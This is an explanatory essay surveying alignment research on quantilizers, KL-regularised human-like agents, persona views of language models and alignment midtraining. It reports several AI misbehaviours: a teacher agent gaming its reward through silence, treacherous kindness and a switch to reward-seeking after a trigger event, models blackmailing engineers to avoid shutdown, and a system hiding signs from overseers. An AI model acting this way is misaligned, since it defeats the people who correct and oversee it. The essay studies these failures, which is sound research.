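The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduced the "quantilizer", an idea of its researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor was concerned about systems that maximise a goal which leaves out something people care about. Such a system, told to make money on the stock market, might do so even if it caused a crash. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of the distribution.

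Suppose $q = 0.01$, so the system picks from the best 1% of human-like actions. It leaves out the other 99% and multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 100. An action that a person would take once in a million times becomes at most a one in 10,000 event. In general, if $D(a)$ is the probability that a person takes action $a$, the quantilizer takes it with probability

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

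The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the expected harm of acting like a person, or 100 times in this example. This limit holds even if the goal is badly wrong and nobody has specified in advance which actions are harmful, how harmful they are or why. Taylor also proved that no strategy with this guarantee does better on the stated goal.

The guarantee also covers a loophole in simpler proposals. A system that only has to do well enough could build a second system that maximises the goal without restraint, because that would be good enough. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people would hardly ever do it.

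A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ can still do a lot of harm, because it can make a harmful action up to 100 times as likely as it would be for a person. If a person's decisions in some job cause $1,000 of accidental damage on average, the quantilizer's could cause $100,000. If people take a harmful action 1% of the time and it scores well, the quantilizer may take it every time. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system makes ten decisions and quantilizes each one separately, a combination of ten choices can become $100^{10}$ times as likely as it would be for a person, which is no protection. Ranking complete ten-step plans keeps the factor at 100, but then the system does only about as well as a person would on the best of 100 tries, which may not be far beyond human ability.

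*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simple games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward instead of moving forward, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human-controlled runs that scored highest on the flawed reward, and they beat the reinforcement learning agents in all three games.

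Imitating all the runs was a harder baseline to beat. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better than this with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. Small samples may have contributed, since the pinball game had 380 human runs and the best 1% of them is about four games.

Carey also found that the guarantee holds no matter how much worse the true result is than the flawed reward suggests, as long as it can be better by only a limited amount. If the flawed reward can underestimate good actions without limit, plain imitation has the best guarantee.

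In the comments on *explained simply quantilizers*, a LessWrong post, one reader pointed out that best-of-$n$ sampling from a trusted language model is already nearly a quantilizer. Another thought that anyone could build a proper one from a base model today, but expected it to perform too poorly to be useful. Google DeepMind similarly doesn't expect weaker optimisation in general to be worth the loss in performance, because it would restrict a system's planning everywhere (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025).

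### Diplomacy agents that stayed human-like

Staying close to human behaviour improves results in some tasks, such as the board game Diplomacy. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, writing their orders secretly and revealing them at once. A player can order a unit to support another player's attack, so alliances matter, although only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and must signal their intentions through their moves.

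Ordinary self-play goes wrong here because an agent that learns only from copies of itself develops its own signals. DORA, an agent trained without human games, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played poorly in the full game with anyone but itself.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept a search close to human play. They first trained a network to imitate people. Their search then looked for orders with a high expected score, minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the imitation network. When the search has run for a long time, it settles on

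$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{\,Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau$ is the imitation network's policy and $Q(a)$ is the average score of action $a$. This is the same reweighting as before, with $\lambda$ as the price.

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the search predicted people's orders as accurately as the imitation network did, and its average score was 1.4 times as high. At $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% higher than searches without a penalty, and its predictions were about 6% more accurate. Two agents trained by self-play matched human orders only 29.1% and 37.8% of the time.

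Jacob and colleagues found the same pattern in chess and Go. A high value of $c$ in AlphaGo Zero's search formula keeps the search close to the moves the network favours. With a suitable value, a search on top of the strongest Maia model predicted the moves of players rated 1900 to 1999 in 54.3% of positions, against 53.2% for Maia alone. With too low a value, the figure fell to 52.4%. A little search probably helps because strong players also plan ahead. With some settings, the search won more than 90% of its games against the network alone and still predicted human moves better than the network did.

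*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of search inside self-play training. Its agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as following human habits to varying degrees, drawing a value of $\lambda$ for each of them between 0.0001 and 0.1. Diplodocus itself plays at 0.0001, except on the first turn, so human habits barely constrain its own choices.

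They tested two versions in 200 games, each with one AI agent and six people who didn't know which player was the agent. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. With seven players in each game, an average player would score about 14%.

| Player | Rank among 43 | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 50 |
| Best-rated person | 2 | 25% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 50 |
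| DORA | 32 | 13% | 50 |

The two Diplodocus agents' scores have standard errors of four points, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that either is better than the best human players. They conclude that Diplodocus plays at least as well as the experts who took part.

Three experts then judged games without knowing which agent had played them. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the most human-like, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-High "a boring human, but a human nonetheless." Another said Diplodocus-Low made moves a person wouldn't, and that those moves were stronger for it. One expert also thought Diplodocus-High was mostly out for itself, so human-like play wasn't always considerate.

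Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that began as an imitation of people and then learned by self-play, with no penalty for departing from human play. Its play moved away from human play as training went on. Diplodocus-High, whose training included the penalty throughout, improved its score considerably and still predicted human moves well. Starting from human data was therefore not enough to keep the agent human-like, but adding the penalty throughout training was.

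This is good evidence that an optimiser can become strong while staying close to human behaviour. But it comes from a game in which behaving strangely puts the agent at a disadvantage, because the other players are people who need to understand its signals. An agent working alone on a proof or a company's accounts has no such reason to stay recognisably human. The agent's strength was also measured against human players, so the results don't show how far beyond them an agent could go under the same penalty.

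### Why closeness to an imitator is not closeness to a person

All these methods measure distance from a model of human behaviour, because nobody can write down the probability that a real person would take each action. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that using a model instead of the real probabilities can remove most of the protection.

Two policies can each have a small KL divergence to a third and still have a large one between them, which is impossible with ordinary distance. Suppose a person never forges a signature, while an imitator trained on that person's behaviour does so once in 1,000 times, and an optimised agent does so exactly as often as the imitator. The divergence from the person to the imitator is 0.001 nats, and the divergence from the agent to the imitator is zero. But the divergence from the agent to the person is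 infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the person never does. Imitation training controls the divergence from person to imitator, and the penalty controls the divergence from agent to imitator, but neither controls the divergence from agent to person, which is the one that matters for keeping the agent close to human behaviour.

A careful imitator must assign some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the demonstrations and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length.

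Suppose such an imitator has learned from years of records of an office assistant, all from before 2030. One program predicts that the assistant will always behave as in the past. Another predicts that the assistant will behave this way until 2030 and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the records equally well, so the second gets less weight only because it is longer. If the additional instructions take 30 bits, the second program's weight is still at least $2^{-30}$, or about a billionth, of the first's.

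An agent trained to earn reward can exploit the one-in-a-billion probability that the imitator gives the second program. It can imitate the assistant until 2030 with almost no divergence from the imitator, then switch permanently to the second program's behaviour. Making an event certain when the imitator gave it a probability of $2^{-30}$ adds $30 \times \log 2$, or about 21 nats, to the divergence. This happens only once, however long the agent goes on acting, because its behaviour after the switch keeps matching a program that the imitator already included. The actual assistant's character doesn't change this amount, since none of the records cover 2030.

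Theorem 1 generalises this to any reward function and any event that has never happened before. For any target below the highest achievable reward, some policy reaches the target once the event happens, while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward function, the event and the target, and includes a constant for the code that searches for good actions. It doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or on what the demonstrators would have done.

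More training data barely helps, because it can only make simple events less likely to be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unrecorded road conditions despite enormous datasets.

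The theorem matters for safety if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it often is, since the surest way to get maximal reward permanently may be to take control of the process that assigns it and stop people from interfering. They still prefer KL divergence to the alternatives, because it at least rules out any action to which the model of human behaviour gives zero probability. If the penalty were instead based on the total change in probabilities, every action that became more likely would be one that maximises the reward, even with a perfect model of a trustworthy person.

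The ideal imitator can't exist in practice because it needs unlimited computation, and real networks may distribute their uncertainty differently. The theorem also doesn't give a typical size for the divergence. If the extra program took 1,000 bits, the switch would add 693 nats of divergence, far more than a single best-of-1,000 choice. But for an agent that writes a million tokens, this averages less than 0.001 nats per token, so a developer who monitored only the per-token average would hardly notice the change.

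### The silent teacher

To test whether any of this happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model from Mistral. The base model played a student in a conversation, and an agent built on the same base model played the teacher. A separate program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

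The usual fixed penalty per nat failed at every setting tried. The agent ignored a low penalty once it discovered a high-reward strategy, and a penalty high enough to prevent this kept it from learning anything. The agent was therefore given a fixed total budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student was cheerful. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing rather than to encourage the student. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, and short exchanges left room for many empty replies. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence. Staying silent then used little more, because after a few empty turns in a row, more empty turns are likely under the base model too. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more turns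 into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it used nearly the whole budget trying to establish the silence and didn't fully succeed.

Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to compare the teachers' behaviour in pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Preferred as the better teacher | Judged more complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
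| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The teacher became worse and simpler as the budget grew. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can make an event certain if the base model gives it a probability of at least one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base model but was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing trained it.

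When they made the conversations longer without raising the budget, the average divergence per token fell. But silent replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, since more of the conversation came after the switch. They recommend that developers track total divergence rather than divergence per token.

The experiment confirms part of the argument, namely that an optimiser can make a simple behaviour routine while keeping a small KL divergence from an imitator that gives that behaviour very low probability. It doesn't test the claim that behaviour with near-maximal reward is generally simple, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The harm was a rude teacher, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the failure precisely. They also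 used only a few training runs and discarded one 10-nat run whose agent earned much less reward than the others.

### An imitator that leaves out what it isn't sure of

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to change the imitator instead of the penalty. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over all the explanations that fit the demonstrations. Their pessimistic imitator keeps only the explanations with enough weight to be plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it.

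Suppose two explanations of how an accountant handles an unfamiliar error remain plausible. Under one, the accountant reports it 90% of the time and asks a colleague 10% of the time. Under the other, the accountant reports it 70% of the time, asks a colleague 10% of the time and hides it 20% of the time. Averaging the two gives hiding a probability of 10%, which an optimiser could raise. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lower of its two probabilities, so reporting gets 70%, asking 10% and hiding zero. These add up to 80%, and the system hands the decision to a person the remaining 20% of the time.

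If the true description of the accountant is among the plausible explanations, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the accountant does. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the accountant. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the accountant would never take, so an agent with a finite budget can't take it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a move from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

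This requires the system to ask for help. An earlier result by Cohen and others shows that the requests become rarer over time, because the cubes of the probabilities of asking add up to a finite number. But if the probability of asking at step $t$ were $t^{-0.4}$, that sum would be finite and the system would still ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

The larger problem is that nobody knows how to build such an imitator for a language model. One could train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but the models might share a gap, so Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. They have no experimental results for the pessimistic version.

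They also concede that any penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. They write that their paper has "no roadmap to A+ performance", only one to results that are decently superhuman and not catastrophic. The other methods face a similar trade-off, because KL divergence measures how rare something is under the base policy, and a brilliant idea can be as rare as a terrible one. A KL budget large enough to make a one-in-29-billion proof routine would also be large enough to make an equally rare act of sabotage routine, if the reward favoured it.

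### Whether developers use the penalty

It isn't clear how many of the models trained with checkable rewards have a KL penalty. The conference version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) still states that all cutting-edge language models are agents regularised with one. That was a fair description of training on human feedback, where the penalty has been standard since early work such as ChatGPT's training.

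Papers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often include the penalty in their formulas. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes it as commonly added, and both *Beyond Normalization* (2026) and *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) define the method with it. But these definitions are for proving results and don't show what the companies do. Some open recipes leave the penalty out. DAPO, released in 2025 by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it because a model that learns to reason at length is expected to move far from where it started.

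Finished models give some indirect evidence. Kang and colleagues' figures imply a shift of about 1.9 nats per token for Qwen3 14B, or roughly 480 nats over 256 tokens. This isn't directly comparable with Cohen and colleagues' budgets of 10 and 20 nats, because it may partly reflect the prompts and is measured from the human text to the model, the opposite direction from the penalty. Still, a shift of that size would be hard to reconcile with a tight limit on total divergence.

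A model trained without the penalty still behaves much like a human at first, because it starts as a model trained to imitate humans. A short run with a narrow reward may change little beyond the behaviour it rewards. But the Diplomacy agent that started from human play and had no penalty played less like a human the longer it trained, and the same could happen to such a model.

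## Whether human values carry over past human-level competence

If a developer trains a model on checkable rewards without penalizing departures from human behaviour, only the habits the model learned from imitation can keep its values human. According to the anchor argument, those habits won't extend to abilities the model gained in other ways.

People mean different things when they say that the anchor fails above human level. They may mean that it is absent, as in AlphaZero, which never learned from people. They may mean that it weakens, so that a model that began with human habits keeps fewer of them as outcome optimisation continues. Or they may mean that nobody knows what happens to it, because nobody has yet watched a general-purpose system go far beyond human ability. The training recipe shows whether the anchor is absent, and researchers can measure weakening in current models, but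 evidence about what happens far above human level is necessarily indirect.

### How motives come along with skills

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes pretraining as turning observations into behaviour. A model that observes that the next letter is "a" becomes more likely to write "a" in that context. He argues that nothing like this happens in a brain. Someone who hears a word learns to expect a sound, but saying the word takes commands to the larynx, and there is no simple way to convert the expectation into those commands. People copy others because they want to. They may try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, but probably won't if someone they despise does.

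Byrnes imagines an observer without social instincts who sees a man called Ahmed in a queue and learns that he wants ice cream, that queueing gets it for him and that nobody minds. None of this gives the observer a reason to queue, unless the observer also wants ice cream. Such an observer could understand people very well and still not care about them, as a hunter can predict what an animal wants and then kill it. By contrast, a language model trained on records of people queueing continues those records with more queueing. Byrnes thinks the model also acquires human-like desires, habits and beliefs, since they underlie the behaviour it learns to produce.

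An agent's reasons for cooperating matter most when circumstances change. Suppose cooperating benefits an agent in 95% of situations. Byrnes thinks many people wrongly expect an agent that cooperates in those situations to cooperate in the other 5% too. Most humans would, because they care about fitting in and following norms, and so would a model that imitates them. An agent that cooperates only for its own benefit would have no reason to cooperate in the other 5%.

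He divides a base model's behaviour into kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn into betrayal if a good opportunity arose, and everything else, such as grumpy or incoherent replies. Human text contains far more lasting kindness than treacherous kindness. Training on human feedback removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour, but it can't separate the two sorts of kindness, because they look the same to raters.

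Suppose the base model's behaviour is 60% lasting kindness, 2% treacherous kindness and 38% other things. If feedback training removes the other things, the ratio of lasting to treacherous kindness is still 30 to 1, or about 97% to 3%. Training for results can change that ratio. If the treacherous behaviour grows 1.5 times as fast as the lasting kind in each of ten rounds, it ends up as about two-thirds of the total. At 1.1 times as fast, it ends up as about 8%.

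So much depends on how strongly the rewards favour treachery. Byrnes calls this an exchange rate between competence and trustworthiness. He thinks developers can improve it, for example by fixing training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can get it to zero. He considers the current rate unfavourable, partly on theoretical grounds and partly because heavy users report that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did.

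### Which humans an AI imitates

If a model gets its values by imitation, changing the text it learns from should change its values. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

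The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it serve the model's own. Options like the second would tempt an AI with almost any goal, which is why Tice and colleagues used these scenarios. The invented documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles, but not the 1,503 drawn from textbooks.

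| Training text | Bad choice, article questions | Bad choice, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

On the article questions, the model could partly repeat the documents' descriptions of what an AI would do. It couldn't do this on the textbook questions, but the good examples still cut the rate of bad choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples had no effect. The model trained on ordinary text picked the bad option 45% of the time, which is only a weak preference, since choosing at random would give 50%.

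These results support the claim that an imitator's dispositions come from its text, but they also complicate it. The anchor argument depends on a model being as decent as most of the people who wrote the text. But when a developer tells the model that it is an AI, the best guide to what comes next may be what people have written about AIs, much of which is science fiction and warnings. So even before reinforcement learning, a base model playing an AI may be less firmly anchored to ordinary human decency than one playing a person. Developers can also strengthen the anchor on purpose, which Byrnes allows for in his account of pretraining but doesn't discuss at length.

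Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of answers that trained the models to prefer the better one. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The documents also worked when a model was trained on them only in the last 1% of its training. After the further training, that model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for one trained on them throughout. The extra documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

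In one result that fits less well, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better after the further training than the model that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of behaving badly. If so, pretraining may sometimes leave a model with lasting knowledge of a kind of behaviour more than a lasting inclination towards it.

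The study has larger limits as evidence about superhuman ability. The models were well behind the best of their time, and a model's choice between two written options is weak evidence of what it would do over a long task. Tice and colleagues ran each version only once because of the cost. They also did not use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is the type of training that will wear the anchor away if the argument is right. So the study is good evidence that dispositions from pretraining survive ordinary assistant training, but it is no evidence about whether they survive heavy optimisation for results.

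### Byrnes's two routes to superintelligence

Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that random actions almost never achieve anything impressive, so an AI that founds companies and runs them for years, or invents new fields of science, must have some way of finding the right actions. He thinks that in practice this can only be imitation or outcome optimisation, and that outcome optimisation produces ruthless systems unless programmers find a way to prevent it.

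From this he derives a choice between two futures:

1. Language models go on getting their abilities mainly by imitation. They never get far beyond human data, so they never become superintelligent, and someone eventually builds a superintelligence with another method that relies on outcome optimisation.
2. Someone finds a way to take language models far beyond human data. The only way to do this is to give them the full power of outcome optimisation.

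Byrnes expects the first future, but says it hardly matters which one happens, because in both, superintelligence comes from outcome optimisation and is ruthless by default.

Byrnes's claim is only about the default. He says that people also get their abilities from reinforcement learning and planning, and that most people aren't ruthless. He credits this to social instincts, which evolution built into the brain's reward system. He has spent years trying to work out how these instincts work, so that engineers could give an AI something similar. He therefore thinks an AI could optimise outcomes and have decent values, but that nobody yet knows how to build one. He also has no objection to ruthless optimisers that play chess or design chips.

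In the first future, the anchor is absent because the new kind of system doesn't learn by imitation. In the second, the anchor is present at the start, so the argument works only if something removes it. One commenter suggested to Byrnes that a language model trained with reinforcement learning might come to pursue outcomes and still have human-like goals, because it began with imitation. Byrnes's answer relies on his sealed box, in which knowledge selected by results gradually dilutes whatever came from pretraining. He is claiming that the anchor weakens, not that it disappears, and the speed depends on how much a system has to learn for itself and what it gets rewarded for.

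Byrnes repeated the point in a 2026 interview with the podcast Doom Debates. If somebody found a way for language models to keep updating their weights with new and correct knowledge, he said, the models would become less friendly and more ruthless. The host, Liron Shapira, was surprised that coding agents had become so capable while still doing their task and then waiting for the next instruction, and he counted this as a small reason for optimism. Byrnes replied that today's systems get most of their ability from imitation, so their friendliness is weak evidence about systems that don't.

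That reply is weaker for the second future than for the first. Developers already train coding agents with large-scale reinforcement learning, so some of the agents' ability comes from optimising for outcomes. If a language model becomes ruthless in proportion to how much of its ability comes from outcome optimisation, some sign of this should appear before the model becomes superintelligent. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also make the second future seem less hypothetical. But in mathematics a proof checker rules out most ways of cheating and nobody stands to lose from a proof, so those results are little evidence of how such a system would treat people.

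### A reward that listens to people

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton expect people to keep adjusting an AI's reward, and do not expect human values to carry over from imitation. If a user wants to get fitter, the system might combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and change how it weighs them based on the user's reactions. If an AI were trying to make as many paperclips as possible, its reward could change when people showed concern, before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that learning from the physical world takes time, as drug trials do, and that this may slow AI progress enough for people to react.

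Byrnes replied in a 2025 post that this plan has an unsolved technical alignment problem. As he explains in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, algorithms that maximise reward turn harmless-sounding goals into dangerous ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make sure the human is happy, even by forcibly drugging them. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

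A tutoring system shows how this affects a reward that adapts. Suppose students give honest lessons an average rating of 4.0 out of 5, and give 4.5 to lessons that make them feel they have mastered a subject. A system that learns from the ratings will move towards the higher-rated lessons. If a school notices and changes the reward, the same problem can arise with the new one. A more capable system might also foresee the change. If it expects the change to lower its reward, it has a reason to hide the signs that would prompt the school to act.

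Silver and Sutton's plan to keep correcting the reward through human feedback works best while people can see what the system is doing and the system can't influence their judgement. Both conditions become less likely to hold as its ability grows. Silver and Sutton are right that a reward doesn't have to be fixed in advance, and small corrections may prevent many ordinary failures. But continuing human feedback is the plan's link to human values, so that link fails whenever the feedback does. Byrnes's alternative, a reward modelled on human social instincts, wouldn't need constant correction, but nobody knows how to write one.

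### Whether a character can grow into a superintelligence

Most developers start from a language model, so for them the question is what happens to a character that already exists. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), like janus, see a pretrained model as able to play many characters. They argue that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the system behaves.

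This view explains why a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Writing insecure code unasked is evidence of a malicious character, so the training made the model more likely to play one. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, the internal feature most responsible for such changes was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training brought out a character the model had already learned.

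Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the character to survive further training. Developers may be drawing out abilities that the model already has, in which case the model changes little. And when a network needs to pursue goals, reusing its ability to play goal-directed characters is simpler than developing a new ability. They compare this reuse with evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

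They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more training after pretraining, and they are unsure about the second. AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any character to draw on. They also describe an intermediate case, in which developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to guess which character each user would find most engaging and play that one. None of the characters needs to care about engagement, but the system as a whole pursues it. The characters could then all remain human-like while values outside them determined what the system did.

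Developers greatly expanded this later training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that the persona view still predicted models' behaviour as well as before. This is an informal judgement by people who work on one company's models, but it covers a period when the weakening Byrnes predicts should have sped up.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona view for current models but argues that it will stop working. The author, apparently the researcher Jonathan Bostock, gives the example of a robot that wants to make coffee when a baby is in the way. A friendly character wouldn't suggest kicking the baby aside, and would reject the suggestion if it came up anyway. Both responses depend on the model knowing what kicking a baby means and how a kind person would feel about it.

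A superintelligence would have to make choices about things no human has a concept for. The post illustrates this with a nonsense example: what would a virtuous Claude from 2026 think about "plorking humanity's greenge"? No text contains the answer, so training has to extend Claude's character to cases the text doesn't cover. People gradually adjust what they want as they learn new things. Reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems is a very different process, and according to the post, there is no reason to expect it to lead to the same values.

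In the discussion below the post, the author described how human traits might fade. Suppose a model reasons on average as well as someone with an IQ of 160 writes, but its attempts vary. Training rewards attempts closer to 200 and discourages those closer to 120. The parts of the network that learned to predict people are most active in the weaker attempts, because the text they learned from has many authors at 120 and almost none at 200. Each round of training would therefore reduce the influence of those parts and increase the influence of new ones.

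*how does reinforcement learning affect models* similarly argues that gentle reinforcement learning might look like choosing between characters, because rewards favour traits such as care and helpfulness. It argues that strong reinforcement learning instead favours any strategy that works, whether or not a human-like character would use it. It leaves open what happens at intermediate strengths.

### The case for values persisting

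One critic of the post objected that a model never reaches a point where it discovers it is superintelligent and has to guess how a superintelligence would behave. Developers alternate between training for ability and training for character, so the critic argued that the traits they reinforce should mostly persist. The critic saw the serious danger as a character that was false from the start, such as one that displayed good values to please its raters and dropped them once it had power. The author replied that this confuses the network with the character it plays. Reasoning models improved on earlier ones by doing something other than playing a cleverer person, the author argued, so their new abilities need not belong to the character.

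The critic also disputed what reinforcement learning adds, arguing that rewarding a correct proof strengthens the parts of the network that do mathematics. Those parts have no goals of their own, because the model uses them for whatever goal a user sets and is rewarded for doing what the user asked. The model could therefore get better at reaching arbitrary goals while keeping the same character. Human traits that cause mistakes, such as getting distracted, would fade, but few people would want to keep them.

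The critic allowed for two exceptions. A model that learns to cheat its training tasks isn't serving the user's goal, and rewarding relentless focus could strengthen an unwelcome character, because the best-known fictional AIs that never give up are destructive, like those that turn the world into paperclips. The critic suggested periodically mixing character training into the reinforcement learning, keeping the model's reasoning in readable English, and adding text in which people and AIs pursue good ends with the same determination.

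Other readers pointed out that training text does contain kind superintelligences, such as the AIs that run the Culture in Iain Banks's novels. The author answered that Banks wrote those characters, so a model that learned from the novels can imitate a human's idea of a superintelligence. The author argued that selecting such a character doesn't give the model superintelligent ability, which has to come from new circuitry, and saw no reason for that circuitry to resemble the parts of the network that imitate Banks.

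That conclusion seems too strong. Training adjusts a network already full of representations of human concerns, and if reusing them is the easiest way to raise the reward, training will reuse them. The documents of Tice and colleagues were also invented stories about imaginary AIs, and they changed how real models answered. But those models were only choosing between two options that a person could understand. The author's argument about unfamiliar choices still stands, because even a perfectly preserved value may not settle them.

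Suppose people want an AI to care about every sentient being, and they define sentience for it. The AI later learns enough about brains to see that human babies don't meet the definition. If it follows the definition, it may do something that horrifies the people who wrote it. If it instead follows a list of beings they told it to care about, it keeps any mistakes in the list. People would have to work out what they really value, because the training text doesn't contain the answer. A critic replied that people count as sharing a value even when they disagree about difficult cases. That is true, but a superintelligence might face difficult cases far more often than people do.

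Two further replies reframed the question. One was that people made far more intelligent by drugs or surgery would also have no examples of kind superintelligences to follow, so the problem isn't unique to AI. The other was that developers could aim for trustworthy AI researchers at about human level, which do have examples to follow in the training text, and leave them to work out how to align anything smarter. This plan depends much less on human values carrying over past human level, but it works only if those researchers recognise when they don't have a solution and their employers listen.

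### Tests of implanted motives

Several groups have tried to strengthen the motives a model learns from text by training it on suitable documents between pretraining and later training, a stage called alignment midtraining. Their results are evidence about whether those motives survive the later training.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were supposed to follow. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on the principles in the documents. Anthropic used a related method after finding that AI models, including its own, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on material about Claude's principles, including stories of AIs that follow them. The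 model then behaved better in kinds of tests it hadn't trained on, and the improvement lasted through some reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's follow-up to the work of Tice and colleagues, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, had less encouraging results. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear after developers trained the model to reason, and that the method brought no clear improvement in more realistic conversations and tasks.

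Baines and colleagues ran the most direct test of how fragile such motives are. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter with rules about fairness between crews, and another described AIs that choose the cheapest crew. The researchers had a 110-billion-parameter model read 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then trained it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest cost led to the same choice. They then tested it on assignments in which the two led to different choices.

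The model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one that had read about costs chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both models had the same examples, so their different motives came from the documents. Baines and colleagues then replaced 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model then followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

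Rules that the model had only read about also carried over poorly. When the training examples demonstrated five of the charter's clauses and left out two, the model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. The gain shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without demonstrating them. Developers would face a similar problem above human level, where they would have to describe good behaviour that nobody can demonstrate.

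In a related experiment, Baines and colleagues replaced the examples with reinforcement learning. After training by example, a smaller model that had read the charter was 34% more inclined to follow it than a model that hadn't. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew. The models whose conduct had changed after the 164 examples still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who checked their values by asking about them would not have noticed the change.

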